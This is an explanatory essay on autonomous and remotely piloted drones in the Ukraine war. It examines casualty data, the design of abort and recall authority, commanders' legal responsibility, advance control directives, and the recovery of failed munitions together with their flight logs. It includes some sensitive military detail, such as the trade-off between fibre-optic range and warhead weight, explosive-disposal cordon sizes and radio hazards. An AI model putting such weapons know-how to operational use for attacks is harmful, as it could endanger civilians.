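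Jamming satellite navigation gives a defender a crude way to divert a long-range drone that its own crew cannot recall. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a warning from the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov that Geran drones, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, can now steer by stored pictures of the terrain, which makes them less dependent on satellites. If the picture-matching works, Ukraine has to shoot them down, and the debris may land on the city. A basic Shahed flies to stored coordinates without a command link, so whoever launches it cannot turn it back.

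On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that have an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Such a system lets a drone fly itself to a target that a person chose, such as a power station. Some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. Kryzhanivska also reports analysts' warnings that Russia is using recent daytime raids by jet-powered drones to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

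### A cable in place of a radio

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam. The picture also stays clear when the drone flies behind a building. The pilot can therefore watch the target until the last moments before impact and still turn the drone away.

Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones have quickly grown from about a fifth to 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses. Their use may not have grown as quickly in other Ukrainian forces, but the figure does show that a force under heavy jamming can keep its pilots in control of most of its drones.

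The drone can fly no further than the length of fibre on its spool, and longer fibre adds weight, which leaves less for the warhead. Suppose a drone can lift 3 kilograms, and its fibre and spool weigh 100 grams per kilometre of range. It can carry a 2-kilogram warhead with 10 kilometres of fibre, but only a 1-kilogram warhead with 20 kilometres. The crew must also stay within the fibre's length of the target, and Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets.

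Cable drones also limit how many drones an army can fly at once, because each needs its own spool and pilot. Charter 97 reports that some newer systems let one operator control dozens of drones. An army with 100 trained pilots can therefore fly about 100 cable drones at once, or in theory several thousand of the newer ones. The experiments on supervision suggest that operators could not watch that many drones closely enough to catch a mistaken dive, so the army gets the larger fleet partly by giving up the override.

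Over a city, the cable can also snag on a roof, a tree or a tram wire. If it breaks, the drone follows its programmed response to a lost link, as a radio-controlled drone does when its radio fails. Fibre suits short attacks along a front far better than a flight of a hundred kilometres or an hour's search for launchers.

### Casualties from short-range drones

Civilian casualties from short-range drones in Ukraine more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine verified 226 civilians killed and 1,528 injured by these drones in 2024, and 577 killed and 3,288 injured in 2025 (*2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022*, 2026). In October 2026, the United Nations counted 448 casualties (68 killed and 380 injured), about 40 per cent above the monthly average for 2025.

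Short-range drones' share of all civilian casualties fell from roughly 26 per cent in 2025 to 19 per cent in October 2026 because missiles, long-range drones and glide bombs killed and injured many more people. Long-range missiles and drones caused 55 per cent of October's casualties, killing 177 people and injuring 1,108. Override rules that covered only the small drones used at the front would leave out most of the weapons that reach cities far behind it.

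The United Nations also gives casualty figures by location, but these combine all weapons. In October, attacks killed 31 people and injured 103 in Zaporizhzhia, and killed 25 and injured 174 in Kyiv. In the Kherson region, casualties fell to 6 killed and 105 injured, perhaps partly because of a temporary local ceasefire.

The figures are much less reliable for places that Russia controls. The UN monitors verified 12 deaths in occupied territory in October. Russian authorities publicly reported at least 90 there and 59 more in Russia, but the monitors lacked the access and independent sources to check most of these reports.

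A better override would have prevented only some of these casualties. On 25 December 2025, a short-range drone hit a car in Kostiantynivka carrying volunteers who were evacuating residents, and killed one of the volunteers. If the pilot mistook the car for a military vehicle, a clearer picture and a working link might have saved that person. If the pilot knew who was in the car, an override would not have helped, because the pilot used the link to carry out the attack. If software finished the attack after the link failed, the pilot could not have called it off in the last seconds. The UN mission recorded the weapon and the victims, but its account is consistent with all three explanations.

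### Who gains from a required override

The main military objection to requiring an override is that it would favor whichever side is better at jamming. An army whose weapons must break off when they lose contact gives up every attack that the enemy can jam, while an opponent that ignores the rule keeps attacking. This is a serious disadvantage for a country defending itself against invasion. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a state facing "an existential threat" will use whatever means it can. He also thinks a human in the loop is largely an illusion, because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine.

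A supervisor who catches only some mistakes is still better than none. Operators in the experiments deferred too often, but they also rejected some bad advice, and a pilot with a live picture can react to a bus that the software was not programmed to detect.

Kramer reports that some experts argue future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a weapon that can check what it is about to hit is safer than a shell that can't. They have a good case if the army would otherwise have fired a shell, but a much weaker one if it would have used a cable-controlled drone, which already has a camera and a pilot.

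Opponents reply that a weapon nobody can supervise should stay out of populated areas. The ICRC takes roughly this position, and the Geneva drafts contain limits on area that could serve the purpose. Such a rule would still allow an army to let its drones finish their attacks despite jamming along a front with few civilians left, but over a town the army would need a working link or a different weapon.

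Because much of the fighting takes place in towns, this arrangement would give some protection to a force that hides its launchers among flats. The attacker could still use cable drones at short range and strike fixed targets at long range if planners had checked them beforehand. It would have to give up striking moving targets in jammed cities beyond the reach of a cable. The restriction makes sense there because software is most likely to encounter civilian vehicles, such as a plumber's van, and nobody can correct it if it mistakes one for a launcher, although some real launchers would escape.

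McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. Valle's article argued in June that full autonomy was perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable militarily. About three weeks later, the Molniya hit Zaporizhzhia. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) still reported that AI could not fully replace the operator. An army may still field software that is worse than a pilot if pilots are scarce or keep getting killed. According to the headline of LB.ua's interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, who speaks for the Ukrainian company Fourth Law, stopping the development is already impossible. The company makes such technology, so it has an interest in people believing this. Armies can still decide where to use the technology, even if nobody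 can stop its development.

A rule that drones must abort an attack if they lose their link over a built-up area would be hard for outsiders to verify, because a drone set to abort may look identical to one set to continue. The enemy would learn which setting a drone had only by capturing it with its memory intact.

### What a wreck can prove

Even in Zaporizhzhia, the best-documented case, some conclusions are better supported than others. The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. They don't show that it chose a target, because a drone flying to stored coordinates would be just as silent. The code is stronger evidence that it did, since Ukrainian officials said the code listed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Kramer's report identifies propane tanks only as the most likely target, and because the drone hit a wall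 first, its final choice has to be inferred.

Nearly all of this comes from the Ukrainian side. Officials showed reporters the remains of two other drones, but as Meduza points out, the *New York Times* article does not show what was left of the fatal one. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that Russia has flown such drones at the city, but somewhat less sure what happened on the fatal flight.

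Most strikes leave far less to examine. A computer in the wreck shows what the drone was able to do, but a Bumblebee might leave the same fragments whether a pilot steered it all the way or it completed the attack on its own. The pilot's video is not conclusive either, because it ends both when the link fails and when the drone explodes. Investigators learn most from drones that did not detonate, and these may differ from the ones that worked.

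To establish that a strike was autonomous, an investigator would need a log showing when the link failed, who or what selected the target, and whether anyone sent a command to stop. The side that launched the drone may hold part of that record but has little reason to publish it after killing civilians, and may even prefer to blame the software for a strike that a pilot intended.

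## Who may order a stop

Armed forces decide in advance who may start an attack and who may stop one, and they allow far more people to stop one. Close air support, in which aircraft strike enemies near friendly troops, is a clear example. A joint terminal attack controller, often a soldier or airman on the ground, directs the aircraft and clears the pilot to release a weapon.

Few people may give that clearance. U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) sets minimum standards for training, certifying and qualifying controllers. A NATO standard, *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), does not consider forward observers qualified to control air attacks, although they are trained to call for artillery fire and correct it. In the examples in *JP 3-09.3*, the American joint manual on close air support, the pilot announces the attack run and waits for the controller to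 reply "cleared hot". (The examples come from the 2014 edition, which a 2019 edition has replaced.)

The same manual makes "ABORT, ABORT, ABORT" the standard call for stopping an attack when the radio is secure. If it isn't, the crew and the controller agree on a code. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, "any player" (anyone taking part in the attack) can make the call. For naval gunfire, *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, a page of instructions for a training simulator, lets anyone order a ship to stop firing when a situation becomes unsafe, but the person who gave the order must cancel it before firing resumes. Neither source is official doctrine, but both describe the same practice. Soldiers learn it early on rifle ranges, where both trainers and trainees must call a cease-fire if they see something unsafe.

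The difference exists because a mistaken release can kill people, while a mistaken stop usually causes a delay of a few minutes. There are exceptions. When troops call for fire from a special forces gunship, the call normally counts as clearance to shoot. If the target is dangerously close to friendly troops, the ground commander must first accept the extra risk, and the call includes the commander's initials.

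Most aborts in close air support happen before the aircraft releases a weapon. After release it may be too late, because some satellite-guided bombs cannot be redirected in flight. A loitering munition is both aircraft and weapon, so an abort call can still stop the attack during most of the dive.

### What a second approval costs

In the earlier example, the operator needs 22 seconds to stop a munition that will hit the plumber's van in 30. Suppose the operator must first ask the mission commander. The operator takes 3 seconds to describe the problem, and the commander takes 7 to decide and 2 to answer. Stopping the munition now takes 34 seconds. Although the operator and commander both make the right decision, the munition hits the van 4 seconds before it would have turned away and kills the people inside.

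Under such a rule, the share of stops that succeed in time would fall from about 95 per cent to about 27 per cent, if the operator's times vary as before, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and the approval adds its own variation of 4 seconds.

Requiring the commander's approval would prevent some needless stops. In the earlier set of 1,000 attacks, an alarm sounded for nine wrong targets and 50 right ones. If the operator acts on every alarm and these timings hold, about 8.5 of the nine wrongful attacks would be stopped in time without the approval requirement, and about 2.4 with it. The requirement would therefore let about six more wrongful attacks go through to avoid at most 50 extra passes over real targets.

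A superior can still take part without slowing the stop. When American troops urgently request air support, the headquarters between them and the air controllers monitor the request and may refuse it, and *JP 3-09.3* treats their silence as consent. This procedure for starting an attack suits stopping one even better, because the commander can hear the operator's call while the munition is already climbing away, then decide what it should do next.

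### Six candidates

An army flying munitions over a city could give the power to stop them to several people.

| Candidate | Speed | Knowledge of the scene | Authority | Risk of mistaken or hostile stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Fastest | The munition's own picture | Needs a standing order | Moderate; an enemy would have to capture or imitate the control station |
| Mission commander | Fast if watching, otherwise slower | The plan, the target's value and other aircraft nearby | Clear | Low, but may be reluctant to stop |
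| Higher headquarters | Slow | Wide but distant | Clear | One false order could stop every munition |
| Safety officer outside the mission | Fast with a separate link | Depends on having a separate picture | Needs a written rule | More needless stops, since missed targets are not this officer's concern |
| Allied or host-state officer | Slow through a liaison officer | Often the best on buildings and residents | Needs an agreement between governments | Moderate; interests may differ |
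| Troops or observers on the ground | Fast if the operator obeys at once | A close view from another angle | Can call, but not control | Highest; an enemy may capture a radio |

The operator is the strongest candidate for stopping a dive, because anyone else without a separate link to the weapon has to go through the operator. But operators may not use this power. Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that people who cannot keep up with a machine may not intervene, even when things seem to be going badly, to avoid blame. A standing order should therefore protect operators who stop an attack in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

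A mission commander knows things the picture does not show, such as a friendly patrol about to enter the street. The commander may also have spent all morning looking for this launcher and be slow to accept that it is a van. A safety officer outside the mission does not have that problem. Test ranges use safety officers to end flights, and in the USS Gettysburg's strike group it was the lawyer who noticed the friendly tracks. But a safety officer who can only telephone the control room may have no more success than the people who radioed the Gettysburg to stop shooting.

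A higher headquarters is badly placed to judge a single attack. In *Putting the Enemy Back in CAS*, Brady describes a strike in the campaign against Islamic State that ground staff controlled by satellite radio from hundreds of kilometres away. The aircrew had found the target convoy themselves, and the nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometres from it. Brady regards this as a misuse of procedures meant to protect troops close to the target. A headquarters might have better reasons to intervene over a city, where it may know that a school has become a shelter, but it can use most of that knowledge before launch. American commanders can declare a no-fire area, which nobody may fire into unless the headquarters approves or friendly troops come under attack from inside it. Such a boundary takes effect without radio delay, although the exception for troops under attack would be hard to leave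 to software.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to start work by 1 October 2027. Each service will set up its own component under it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The approved mission is mainly to build and sustain unmanned forces, so the command seems likely to supply munitions and trained crews more than direct individual strikes. It could usefully teach every operator the same abort procedure. If it also took charge of operations, the Pentagon would have to decide whether the new command or the regional command could call a munition back, preferably so that the operator had to ask only one of them.

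Officers from the host state may recognize immediately that an object identified as a launcher is a plumber's equipment. They do not normally command foreign crews, so their power to stop an attack would have to come from an agreement. Language can also slow them down. NATO controllers read out the title of each line of a target briefing to a pilot because some listeners are not native English speakers. A stop call has to be short enough for everyone to understand without translation.

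Ground troops may have the best view, since they can look through the van's side window. Suppose a soldier takes 3 seconds to call an abort, the operator presses the button 2 seconds later without asking why, and the signal and the turn take another 5 seconds. For the abort to work, the munition must be at least 400 metres away when the soldier starts to speak. If the operator spends 8 seconds weighing the call instead of 2, the minimum rises to 640 metres.

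The soldier may not know which of several munitions is diving, so the call should stop all of them over that street. *JP 3-09.3* warns that when crews time their weapons to hit together, nobody can correct or abort between impacts, so a second call would come too late for the second munition.

Letting several people stop an attack prevents more mistakes but also causes more needless stops. Suppose one person notices four of every ten wrongful attacks in time, and wrongly stops 2 per cent of good ones. Over the same 1,000 attacks, ten of them wrongful, that person would prevent four mistakes and cause about 20 needless stops. Three such people, each able to stop an attack alone, would prevent about eight mistakes and cause about 58 needless stops. As with the alarm, giving more people this power works best if a stop means only another pass.

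These figures hold only if people make mistakes independently. Three officers watching the same video will probably all make the same mistake, such as seeing a launcher where there is none, so adding a soldier in the street helps much more than adding a third officer.

Who should be able to order a stop depends on what the stop does to the weapon. Anyone taking part in the mission should be able to trigger a wave-off, including ground troops and host-state officers whose radios pass a check. Only the operator and the mission commander should be able to order an irreversible stop, such as cutting the motor, because whoever orders it must know what lies beneath the weapon. An enemy who captured a soldier's radio could then delay attacks but could not make a weapon fall on the city.

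### Calling a weapon back, and letting it attack again

A recall is usually less urgent than an abort because the munition is still circling. That leaves time to consider the wider situation, which headquarters may be best placed to judge. If a local ceasefire begins, for example, headquarters knows first, and an operator with a munition in the air may not know about it. Headquarters should therefore be able to recall every munition in the area at once.

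A stop order should leave the details to the crews. Twelve armed munitions that turn for home together may fly through the same airspace, perhaps over the same market. American controllers assign arriving aircraft an altitude and warn them about other traffic, and somebody has to do the same for returning munitions. An operator may also know that one munition lacks the battery to get home and should go to a closed yard instead.

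Letting a stopped weapon attack again is more like a new release than the end of a pause. When ground troops mark a target with an infrared pointer, *JP 3-09.3* requires the aircrew to confirm on every pass, before they receive clearance, that they can see the friendly position and the target or its mark, and clearance for the first pass does not cover the second. A munition that breaks off its attack and then dives again by itself a minute later would skip this confirmation.

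Permission to resume should therefore come from someone with the authority to release a weapon, who has looked at the target again. The naval rule also requires the agreement of the person who called the stop, which is useful because that person may have seen something nobody else did. But a soldier who calls an abort and then loses radio contact could block an attack for the rest of the day. If the mission commander tries to reach the soldier and fails, the commander should be able to resume the attack and should record why.

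The weapon should also check the sender of a restart more strictly than the sender of a stop, because a false restart can kill the people in the van, while a false stop can protect a real launcher for a while. The two commands also need separate controls. In the 2003 Patriot accident, an order meant only to make the launchers ready caused one to fire.

### When two levels give opposite orders

A munition that obeys the latest command it receives could resume an attack that its operator has aborted. Suppose headquarters, which has older information than the operator, orders the attack to continue over a satellite link that takes 3 seconds. One second later, the operator sends an abort over a link that takes 1 second. The abort arrives first and the munition turns away, but it then receives the older order and resumes its dive.

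A safer design keeps the stop in force until an authorised person gives a new release. During the dive, it then doesn't matter who has the higher rank or whose order arrived first, and the two levels of command can argue while the munition circles. The drawback is that a nervous junior operator can hold up an attack that a general wants. That is usually acceptable when the munition is over a city and the target is a parked launcher. It is much less acceptable when a ship's crew is shooting at an incoming missile, since a mistaken stop could sink the ship. Air-defence crews may need one named person whose order to fire overrides another person's stop.

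*JP 3-09.3* has controllers tell pilots who has control when several voices on the radio might confuse them, and pass control explicitly when one controller takes over from another. This settles who can clear an attack, but a crew also needs to know which stop order to follow when two conflict. If the operator orders the munition towards the yard and headquarters orders it to explode in the air, the crew should normally follow the operator's order first, because headquarters can still destroy the munition later but an explosion can't be undone.

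An operator who knows that an attack is unlawful must end it, even against orders. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, allows a defence of superior orders for war crimes only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An operator who can see that the people in a targeted vehicle are civilians could not use this defence. It might be available to an operator who sees only an unclear shape and whose superior has better intelligence.

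### What a commander answers for

Commanders are responsible for what they order and sometimes for what they fail to prevent. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known about war crimes by their subordinates and did not take the available measures to prevent or punish those crimes. Additional Protocol I refers to commanders who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a breach was happening or about to happen. The Rome Statute uses the broader phrase "should have known" for military commanders.

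The difference between the Protocol's wording and the Rome Statute's could matter when a stop function does not work. If the logs of three flights record stop orders that had no effect, a commander who received the logs had the information, even without opening them. A commander who never asked for the logs may escape responsibility under the Protocol's wording but not under the Rome Statute's.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If an operator deliberately lets a munition hit civilians, and the commander knew the operator had done so before, the doctrine fits well. If the software mistakes a van for a launcher and nobody notices, no human subordinate has intended to attack civilians, and the weapon cannot commit a crime. It is simpler to ask what the commander personally decided when launching the weapon than to treat the weapon like a subordinate, as some lawyers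 would.

A commander does not commit a crime just by removing an override. Switching off a radio link may protect a crew from an enemy tracking its signals, and may endanger no civilians if the weapon is over an empty valley. The same decision could help prove that the commander launched an indiscriminate attack if the weapon is over a busy district. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent or knowledge, and carelessness is generally not enough. A commander who merely hoped that the software would work might face a military disciplinary charge instead of a war crimes trial. The state would remain responsible for a violation by its forces in either case.

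Ignoring an override is easier to judge. If the operator reports two civilians in a van and the commander orders the dive to continue, the commander has ordered an attack on civilians. If the commander hears the warning and does nothing, the case depends on what the warning contained and how much time was left. Based on the timings given earlier, a commander who receives the warning 4 seconds before impact cannot prevent the strike, but one who receives it 20 seconds before impact can.

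A weapon can remain under command even when its commander is far away. Devitt quotes the lawyers Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie, who argue that a device is under command if a specific, identifiable person directs its activities and answers for its behaviour. The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS similarly called on states to ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command. The campaign Stop Killer Robots replied in *Box V* (2026) that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. The lawyers are probably right that the law can name a responsible person even if that person has no radio link to the weapon. The campaign has the stronger argument about prevention, because naming that person does not stop the weapon from harming anyone.

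### Instructions written before launch

Devitt proposes "advance control directives" for periods when people cannot intervene because a weapon acts too fast, too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention, or out of contact. They are based on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Commanders would decide in advance, with lawyers and technical experts, what a weapon may do.

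They would first work through scenarios in simulation, slowing down fast decisions and speeding up slow ones until a person could follow them. The directive would then set out the weapon's capabilities, the missions and conditions covered, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, the safety procedures, and who is responsible for what. It could also require soldiers near the weapon to watch it and intervene. The commander who signs would need to know the weapon intimately. More senior commanders would need to understand the main decision points and, generally, accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

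A commander's signed directive for a munition over a city might forbid attacks on anything resembling a civilian van, require the munition to break off if the link fails early in the dive, and name the people who may stop or restart it. An investigator could later compare the flight log with the directive, which would make it harder for the commander to blame an operator who had followed instructions.

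Devitt concedes that a lot of evidence suggests advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness does not follow the course that patients and doctors discussed. War is no more predictable. Ten conditions that may or may not hold, such as a working link or a crowd in the street, produce 1,024 combinations to consider. Devitt answers that designers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions for which planning is possible, and that the machine will not change its decision. The second point counts against the proposal when a bus pulls up beside the launcher, because the decision then needs to change.

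Another objection is that commanders do not risk their own bodies when they sign. Devitt replies that they still risk legal liability and lasting psychological harm. Those risks give commanders a reason to take care, but the comparison with patients still fails because patients make choices about their own treatment, and nobody in the van signed a directive. A hospital patient also usually has a doctor or relative at the bedside to interpret the directive, while only software can interpret it on a munition without a link.

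A commander may also sign after receiving only part of the relevant information, and Devitt argues that such a choice is not free enough for the commander to bear moral responsibility for it. Armies would build up a library of directives and update them for new missions, which would save work but could turn the signature into a formality. The proposal is strongest as a supplement to a working override and for settings that somebody must choose before launch anyway, such as what the weapon does when the link fails. Devitt's list of contents for a directive also includes managing and retrieving damaged weapons, so a commander would have to plan for these tasks before launch, including for a munition that lands on a roof.

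## Who may recover a stopped or failed weapon

If the operator stops the dive towards the plumber's van and the munition lands unexploded on the flat roof of an apartment block, the residents will want it removed. The commander will want to know why it targeted the van, the manufacturer will want to examine its computer, and a prosecutor may want both the computer and the crew's records. No treaty or published military doctrine appears to settle which of them takes charge of an autonomous weapon that has stopped or failed. The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS would have states investigate incidents, but it does not cover recovering the weapon. An answer has to combine rules for unexploded munitions, crashed aircraft and accident inquiries.

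Recovery involves three separate powers: physical access to approach, move or destroy the weapon; custody of the data in its memory and the records in its control station; and permission to reuse the recovered munition and others of the same type. A disposal team has to handle the warhead but does not need to read the logs, and an investigator can study the logs without deciding whether the army flies the type again.

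### Whoever holds the ground

Whoever controls the territory usually decides who can physically reach the weapon, whatever its owner wants. Protocol V to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 2003 treaty on explosive remnants of war, requires each party to mark and clear the remnants in territory it controls as soon as feasible after active hostilities end. If the side that fired the munitions no longer controls the territory, it must help where feasible, for example with money, equipment or specialists. Russia, Ukraine and the United States are parties to the protocol, but Iran is not.

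The protocol's text in the United Nations treaty collection requires parties to record their use of explosive ordnance "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". After the fighting, they must share these records with whoever controls the area, subject to their own security interests. The records include the type, number and likely location of the munitions and how to dispose of them safely, but not flight logs. The protocol can therefore help a team make the munition on the roof safe, but it gives nobody a right to find out why the munition dived at the van.

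Protocol V also does not clearly cover a weapon that was deliberately stopped. It defines unexploded ordnance as munitions that should have exploded but failed to, whereas a munition that its operator disarmed worked as intended. Its other category, abandoned ordnance, covers only munitions that nobody has used. A government could argue that a disarmed munition falls into neither category. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Explosive Ordnance*, a manual that the American armed services share, avoids this gap by defining unexploded ordnance to include ordnance that remains unexploded "either by malfunction or design or for any other cause".

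A failed weapon's owner may be willing to clear it but legally unable to send troops to do so. In a reservation recorded in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Explosive Ordnance Disposal Support to Operations* (2023), the United States says that its law bars its troops on humanitarian clearance missions from physically removing or destroying explosive remnants, unless the work also supports a US military operation. The United States could still pay for the work or train local teams.

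In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth surveillance drone that had come down on its territory. President Obama asked for it back. Iran refused, treating the drone as an intruder in its airspace, and later showed what it described as copies of the aircraft and video from its memory. The United States lost control of the drone's technology. Iran claimed to have taken over the drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Without the wreck, American investigators lacked the best evidence for testing either account.

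In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70, a large combat drone, near Kostiantynivka, apparently after its operators had lost control of it. A fighter also ended the runaway Reaper's flight, but the S-70's wreck fell on ground that Ukraine held. A party to a war may keep the enemy military equipment it captures, so Ukraine had no duty to return anything. Ukrainian specialists found the remains of a glide bomb and listed the drone's Western electronic parts.

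A state that is not at war treats a crash on its territory as a matter for its own authorities. On 10 March 2022 a Soviet-era Tu-141 drone flew across Romania and Hungary and crashed near a student residence in Zagreb, damaging dozens of parked cars but killing nobody. Croatian authorities took charge of the site and dug parts out of the crater. The Tu-141 is a reconnaissance drone, so a disposal team relying on its type would have expected no warhead, but Croatian officials reported that this one had carried a bomb. Russia and Ukraine each denied launching it, so nobody with access to the launch records explained the flight.

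In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones, many of them cheap decoys, entered Polish airspace, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Police and soldiers collected debris from sites across eastern Poland, and Polish prosecutors investigated. Polish media later reported that a missile fired by a Polish fighter, not a drone, had damaged one house. If so, Poland controlled the evidence in an investigation of its own weapon, which shows that a state with access to a wreck because it controls the ground is not necessarily a neutral investigator.

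### Three hundred metres of city

Once someone controls the area, recovery takes seven steps. Responders set up a cordon, find out whether the weapon can still explode, make the explosive safe, secure the data and remove the wreck. Investigators then establish what happened, and someone decides whether the weapon may return to service.

ALSSA bases the size of the cordon on the weight of the explosive, which responders can estimate as half the weight of the munition. For up to 27 pounds of explosive, or a munition of up to about 24 kilograms, they should clear people to a distance of 300 metres, although fragments may fly further. A circle of that radius covers about 0.28 square kilometres. In a district with 15,000 people per square kilometre, a small munition on a roof would therefore require moving about 4,200 people.

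An incident commander runs the cordon. The leader of the disposal team has authority over all work with explosives inside the inner cordon, and advises the incident commander on the risks. This division of authority would suit an autonomous weapon well. A general who urgently wants the weapon's computer should not be able to overrule the team leader and send someone in to retrieve it.

A munition may still be dangerous after its crew reports disarming it. ALSSA tells disposal teams to treat a downed drone of any size, together with its payload, as an improvised bomb. Some munitions have fuzes that react to movement or magnetism, and others have self-destruct timers. An autonomous weapon's targeting software may also still be running. The firing unit should therefore tell the team at once how long any timer has left and whether the weapon acknowledged the last stop command, but the team still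 has to make its own checks.

Radio contact at this stage can be dangerous because some explosives are sensitive to radio waves. ALSSA requires people to keep their transmitters at least 30 metres away. A technician who climbs to the roof with a wireless laptop to save the logs could set off the warhead.

NATO's general principles for disposal give priority first to preserving life and limiting damage, then to identifying and studying new types of munition, and then to restoring freedom of movement. NATO allows these priorities to vary with the situation. For example, a team might blow up a munition that blocks the only road to a hospital, even if that destroys its memory. On an evacuated roof, the team would usually have time to separate the warhead from the computer.

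Who responds can also determine whether the evidence survives. US Army engineers with limited disposal training may destroy certain known munitions, but only by blowing them up in place. Fully trained disposal specialists can also make a weapon safe and keep it for study. If an autonomous weapon may have attacked the wrong target, its commander should send specialists rather than engineers, unless waiting for them would put people in danger.

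Under U.S. Air Force policy, the specialists' tasks include protecting evidence for criminal and accident investigations. ALSSA gives an example from a forward base, where a disposal team answered a report of a downed drone and called in military criminal investigators. Once the team had cleared the site and preserved the drone, access and custody passed to the investigators, who collected the drone and sent it to a laboratory. The drone appears to have been hostile, however, so neither group was collecting evidence against its own side.

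### Thirty minutes to save the logs

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) warns that a flight recorder left with power after a crash can become useless in as little as 30 minutes, because new data may overwrite the old. Investigators should therefore cut the power as quickly as possible. That may be impossible if the weapon is on a roof with a live warhead, because setting up the cordon alone could take half an hour, and disposal teams normally wait before approaching a munition that poses no immediate threat.

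The rules put human safety first, even at the risk of losing evidence, so the designers have to find ways to preserve it. A munition could stop recording when it detects an impact, or keep its last ten minutes in memory that nothing can overwrite. It could also send its main decisions to the control station during the flight. Then if the munition burned on the roof, investigators would still know when it selected the van and the software's confidence score, at least up to the moment the link failed.

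The control station holds the rest of the record, including the operator's commands and the picture on the screen. The firing unit has these files while everyone else is still waiting behind the cordon. After a bad strike, its members have an obvious reason to look at the files first. They may only want to understand what happened, but an operator who has watched the recording repeatedly will remember the event differently. Somebody might also delete a warning that the crew ignored.

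To address this danger, the Department of the Air Force has an interim safety board gather evidence before the full inquiry starts. The people involved in the accident and their immediate supervisors may not sit on the board. The board secures electronic records and lets nobody outside it copy, open or change them. It also collects recordings from other aircraft, radars and security cameras.

The commander of the nearest air base normally appoints this board. If the accident happens far from the unit, the unit's own commander also appoints a board to gather data and preserve evidence. An interim board works solely for the commander who appointed it. Because a crew may control a munition from hundreds of kilometres away, a unit commander who ignored the operator's warning about the van could be choosing who secures the recording of that warning.

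The full board is more independent than the interim board. A higher authority convenes it and must choose impartial members with no personal interest in the case. At least one member must equal or outrank the most senior person involved. But the members may arrive days later and can examine only what the interim board has saved.

The army also has a serious case for secrecy. Logs can reveal to an enemy which objects the software recognises, as the unencrypted Russian module did, as well as which frequencies the weapon uses and where its crew was. Encryption would prevent the enemy from reading the logs, but it would also prevent the host state's police from reading them unless the owner gave the police the key.

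An army can protect the logs from tampering without publishing them. When a flight ends, the control station could calculate a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes them. It would send the fingerprint and an encrypted copy of the files to an investigating office outside the unit before the crew could open them. The host state could receive the fingerprint too, so that if it later obtained the logs, it could check that nobody had altered them since.

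This would not reveal events the software never recorded or false entries made before the flight ended. It would also need a connection to the outside office, which jamming could delay. But it would stop the unit from quietly editing the files, with very little loss of secrecy.

### Two inquiries with different purposes

The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), amended in 2019, separates finding an accident's cause from assigning blame. A safety investigation exists only to prevent further accidents, while a legal investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public disclosure. No one may conduct both for the same accident, and the safety investigator should be disinterested whenever possible.

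Safety investigators may promise witnesses confidentiality, which might persuade an operator to admit looking away from the screen when the munition began its dive. The legal investigators would not receive that statement, but they could question the operator themselves.

The privilege for military safety reports began with a lawsuit over the 1956 crash of an American bomber, according to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*. The only survivor, Lieutenant Machin, sued the propeller's manufacturer and asked for the safety report as evidence. In 1963 a federal court recognised a privilege for such reports because safety investigators could not compel testimony and depended on frank answers. The Supreme Court affirmed it in 1984. The privilege helps an air force learn from mistakes, but it can leave an injured person without the most candid account of the accident.

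Raw logs are not necessarily privileged. The Department of Defense's privilege covers investigators' opinions and confidential statements, but not animations made only from uninterpreted flight-recorder data. Officials must check these animations for military secrets before release. Safety investigators must also share unprivileged facts with other investigators and give them access to the site. A family suing over the deaths in the van could therefore have a claim to data on the munition's flight path, even if the safety board's view of the cause stayed secret.

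It is less clear whether a wrongful engagement counts as an accident. The Department of Defense treats an event that causes death, injury or damage as a mishap unless someone intended the outcome. A munition losing power and falling into a market is plainly a mishap. If a crew uses a munition to destroy a van they mistook for a launcher, and civilians die, the classification is arguable because the crew intended the vehicle's destruction but not the civilian deaths. The rules also exclude damage by direct enemy action, which might include a crash caused by jamming.

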